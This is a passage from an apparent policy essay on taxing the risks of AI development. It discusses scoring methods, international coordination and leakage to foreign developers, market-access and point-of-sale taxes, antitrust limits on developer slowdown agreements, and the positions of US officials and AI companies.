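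The fight over a safety tax would be about the scoring method. Faivre and Cen consider exempting systems that do well on safety benchmarks, and every developer would lobby for the benchmarks on which its own models did best. Lobbyists can weaken a safety standard in the same way, so this problem does not by itself favour direct regulation.

Sharp thresholds are another problem. Under the Sanders bill, a company with gross receipts of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $200 million would lose half its stock. The first company would have a strong reason to stop growing or to split in two.

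#### When the public profits from AI

A government that relies on revenue from AI has a reason to keep the industry growing. The Sanders bill would give every citizen the same reason, because its fund would pay each American about $1,030 a year. If slowing AI down cut the fund's value by a fifth, that payment would fall to about $820, so people who voted to slow AI down for safety would be reducing their own income.

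A charge on risk creates less of a conflict if the money goes into the general budget and nobody's payment depends on it. But that makes the charge harder to enact, because a direct payment is probably the easiest way to win support for a new tax.

### When only one country acts

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have one developer. Removing x units of risk costs the developer's country x²/2 billion dollars. Each unit removed prevents $12 billion of harm, half of it in each country.

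A country that considers only its own citizens will tax risk at $6 billion per unit, because it gets only half the benefit of reducing that risk. Its developer then removes six units. If the two countries acted together, each would charge $12 billion per unit, and each country's developer would remove 12 units.

| Tax per unit in A | Tax per unit in B | Net gain to A | Net gain to B |
|---|---|---|---|
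| $6 billion | None | $18 billion | $36 billion |
| $6 billion | $6 billion | $54 billion | $54 billion |
| $12 billion | $6 billion | $36 billion | $90 billion |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $72 billion | $72 billion |

Both countries do better when both rates are $12 billion than when both are $6 billion, but each would gain by keeping its own rate at $6 billion whatever the other did. Developers face the same prisoner's dilemma. A country can still benefit from acting alone. In the first row, A is $18 billion better off with a tax than without one, even though B does nothing and gains twice as much.

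The case for acting alone weakens if the risky work moves abroad, which economists call leakage. If half of every unit that A removes reappears in B, each unit removed is worth only $3 billion to A, so A's best tax falls to $3 billion. If all of it reappears, A gains nothing. If the work moves to a less careful developer, the tax could make both countries less safe.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an extreme case, in which the leading country restrains its developers while a foreign follower keeps racing. Without the follower, the leading developers would do best to put 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. With the follower, they would lose the lead in about 14 months under that policy.

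| Policy in the leading country | Global chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 80% |
| Least research that keeps the lead (0.85%) | 72% |
| A ceiling on the leading developers | 97% |
| A required lag | 87% |
| 5% for research, with a larger share for safety | 41% |

The ceiling and the lag backfire because much more of the danger then comes from the follower. The best policy in the table allows more capability research than the second one, but also more safety work. Even under the best policy, the follower accounts for about three-quarters of the remaining risk.

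The percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check, including that the technology is very dangerous and that the follower never responds to restraint. The comparison is still useful for designing a tax. A country with foreign rivals should prefer a charge that developers can reduce by making their systems safer over one they can reduce only by slowing down.

#### Would a US tax help China?

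According to Lawfare, many US policymakers believe that China is unwilling or unable to regulate its own AI industry, so American rules would amount to unilateral disarmament. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that governments may have to choose between safety measures and domestic progress, particularly if they think other countries are not taking similar measures.

*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), by the US technology think tank ITIF, offers evidence from Europe that regulation can burden one country's companies more than another's. It reports that American companies have paid 83 percent of all fines under the EU's privacy law, although they provide only 10 percent of the EU's imports of information and communications services. These figures do not show that Chinese developers gained as a result. They also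 concern European rules, whereas a US tax on sales could apply to Chinese companies on the same terms as American ones.

Lawfare treats the disarmament argument as a fallacy but accepts that heavy-handed rules can slow a fast-moving field and protect established firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how, when every country accepts the disarmament argument, all of them profess support for responsible AI but put off real limits because the others might not follow. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

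How much a tax would weaken American developers depends on its design. If the government refunded the revenue to the industry, as Sweden does with its pollution charge, developers as a group would lose little money and would still have a reason to reduce risk. A refund would not remove the delay that comes with safety work.

### Taxes that are harder to escape

#### A common minimum rate

Countries could agree on a minimum tax rate. In the two-country example, a minimum of $9 billion per unit would raise each country's net gain from $54 billion to $67.5 billion. This increase is three-quarters of what the ideal rate of $12 billion would achieve, so an agreement would be valuable even if negotiators settled on a rate below the ideal.

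In 2021, more than 130 countries backed a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits of large multinational companies, which is a partial precedent for an international tax on AI risk. But accountants everywhere already measure profit, whereas countries taxing AI risk would have to agree on how to measure it as well as on a rate. Otherwise, a government could charge the full rate but help its own developers by scoring their risk too low. Inspecting a rival country's most advanced models would also raise security problems.

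#### Charging for access to the market

A large country can require developers to pay the tax as a condition of selling to its customers, wherever they train their models. Suppose a foreign developer would owe the United States $2 billion a year in tax on the risk it creates. If it earns $3 billion a year in profit from American customers, it will pay to stay in the market. If it earns only $1 billion, it will leave, and the United States will lose the product without removing the danger.

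ITIF's complaint about Europe is also evidence that this kind of pressure works. By ITIF's count, the EU took $6.7 billion from American technology companies in 2024, and they kept selling there. But such charges also carry a political risk. ITIF compares the sum with tariff revenue, and a government that sees a foreign charge as a tariff may respond with a tariff of its own.

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, examines how countries and companies use such rules strategically. In their summary for ProMarket, a government first decides whether to regulate, companies then comply or evade, and the regulator decides whether to increase enforcement. A market-access charge makes evasion expensive only if the regulator is willing to exclude a popular product.

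#### Taxing at the point of sale

A tax collected when a customer pays is harder to avoid by moving a data centre. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour taxing AI services at the final sale, because governments can use their existing sales and value-added taxes. They think a tax on computing power would distort investment as long as people remain the economy's main consumers.

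Korinek and Lockwood's advice is about raising revenue, and they explicitly leave out taxes that correct harm. They would exempt sales to businesses, which is sensible for a revenue tax because it avoids raising the cost of production. A safety tax should include those sales, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when the buyer is a company.

To encourage safety, the tax rate would have to depend on the developer's risk score, with the highest rate for foreign sellers that refused an audit. The tax would still miss foreign models that nobody sells in the country, including military systems.

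### An agreement among developers

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down. They would not have to wait for Congress, and they know more about their systems than any tax authority. An agreement could include foreign companies without a treaty. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint slowdown already faces antitrust claims.

Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between developers to slow down. In the two-developer race, the prize is 100 at any speed, so the developers together earn the most by barely moving. If they agreed on a total speed of 2, they would keep 98 between them, but the net gain to society would be only 9.9, compared with 26.1 at the socially best speed of 10. A court would struggle to tell an agreement that protected the public from one that mainly saved the developers money.

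A tax avoids this problem because each developer decides on its own how to respond, and because the government chooses the rate. It also applies to newcomers that never signed an agreement. With the right refund, a tax can leave the developers as well off as an agreement to slow to a total speed of 10 would. The government could instead approve a particular agreement and set its terms, which would protect the developers from lawsuits but require officials to know the right speed.

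### Where the administration and the developers stand

The Trump administration cancelled President Biden's safety reporting requirements for AI developers in one of its first acts and later published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", according to Arbel and Tokson. Its March 2026 proposals to Congress would speed up permits for AI infrastructure, according to NCRC's *Mobility Monitor*. Senators have drafted taxes to address electricity costs, but the administration has relied on a pledge to protect ratepayers, which it had expanded by November 2026.

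Leading developers have supported both taxes and safety measures, but for different purposes. Amodei has called for taxes to redistribute income if AI displaces workers. Altman once proposed an American Equity Fund to share the gains from owning AI, and Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI revived the idea in a recent policy paper. Neither proposal would charge a developer more for a more dangerous model.

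The National reports that Amodei wants independent evaluators, common standards, international cooperation and more government authority over particularly dangerous uses. Altman and Musk have also backed more oversight. The National suggests that common rules appeal to their companies partly because no company would have to hold back alone. A tax on risk would offer the same protection, but unlike most of the rules they have endorsed, it would also charge them for the risk that remained.
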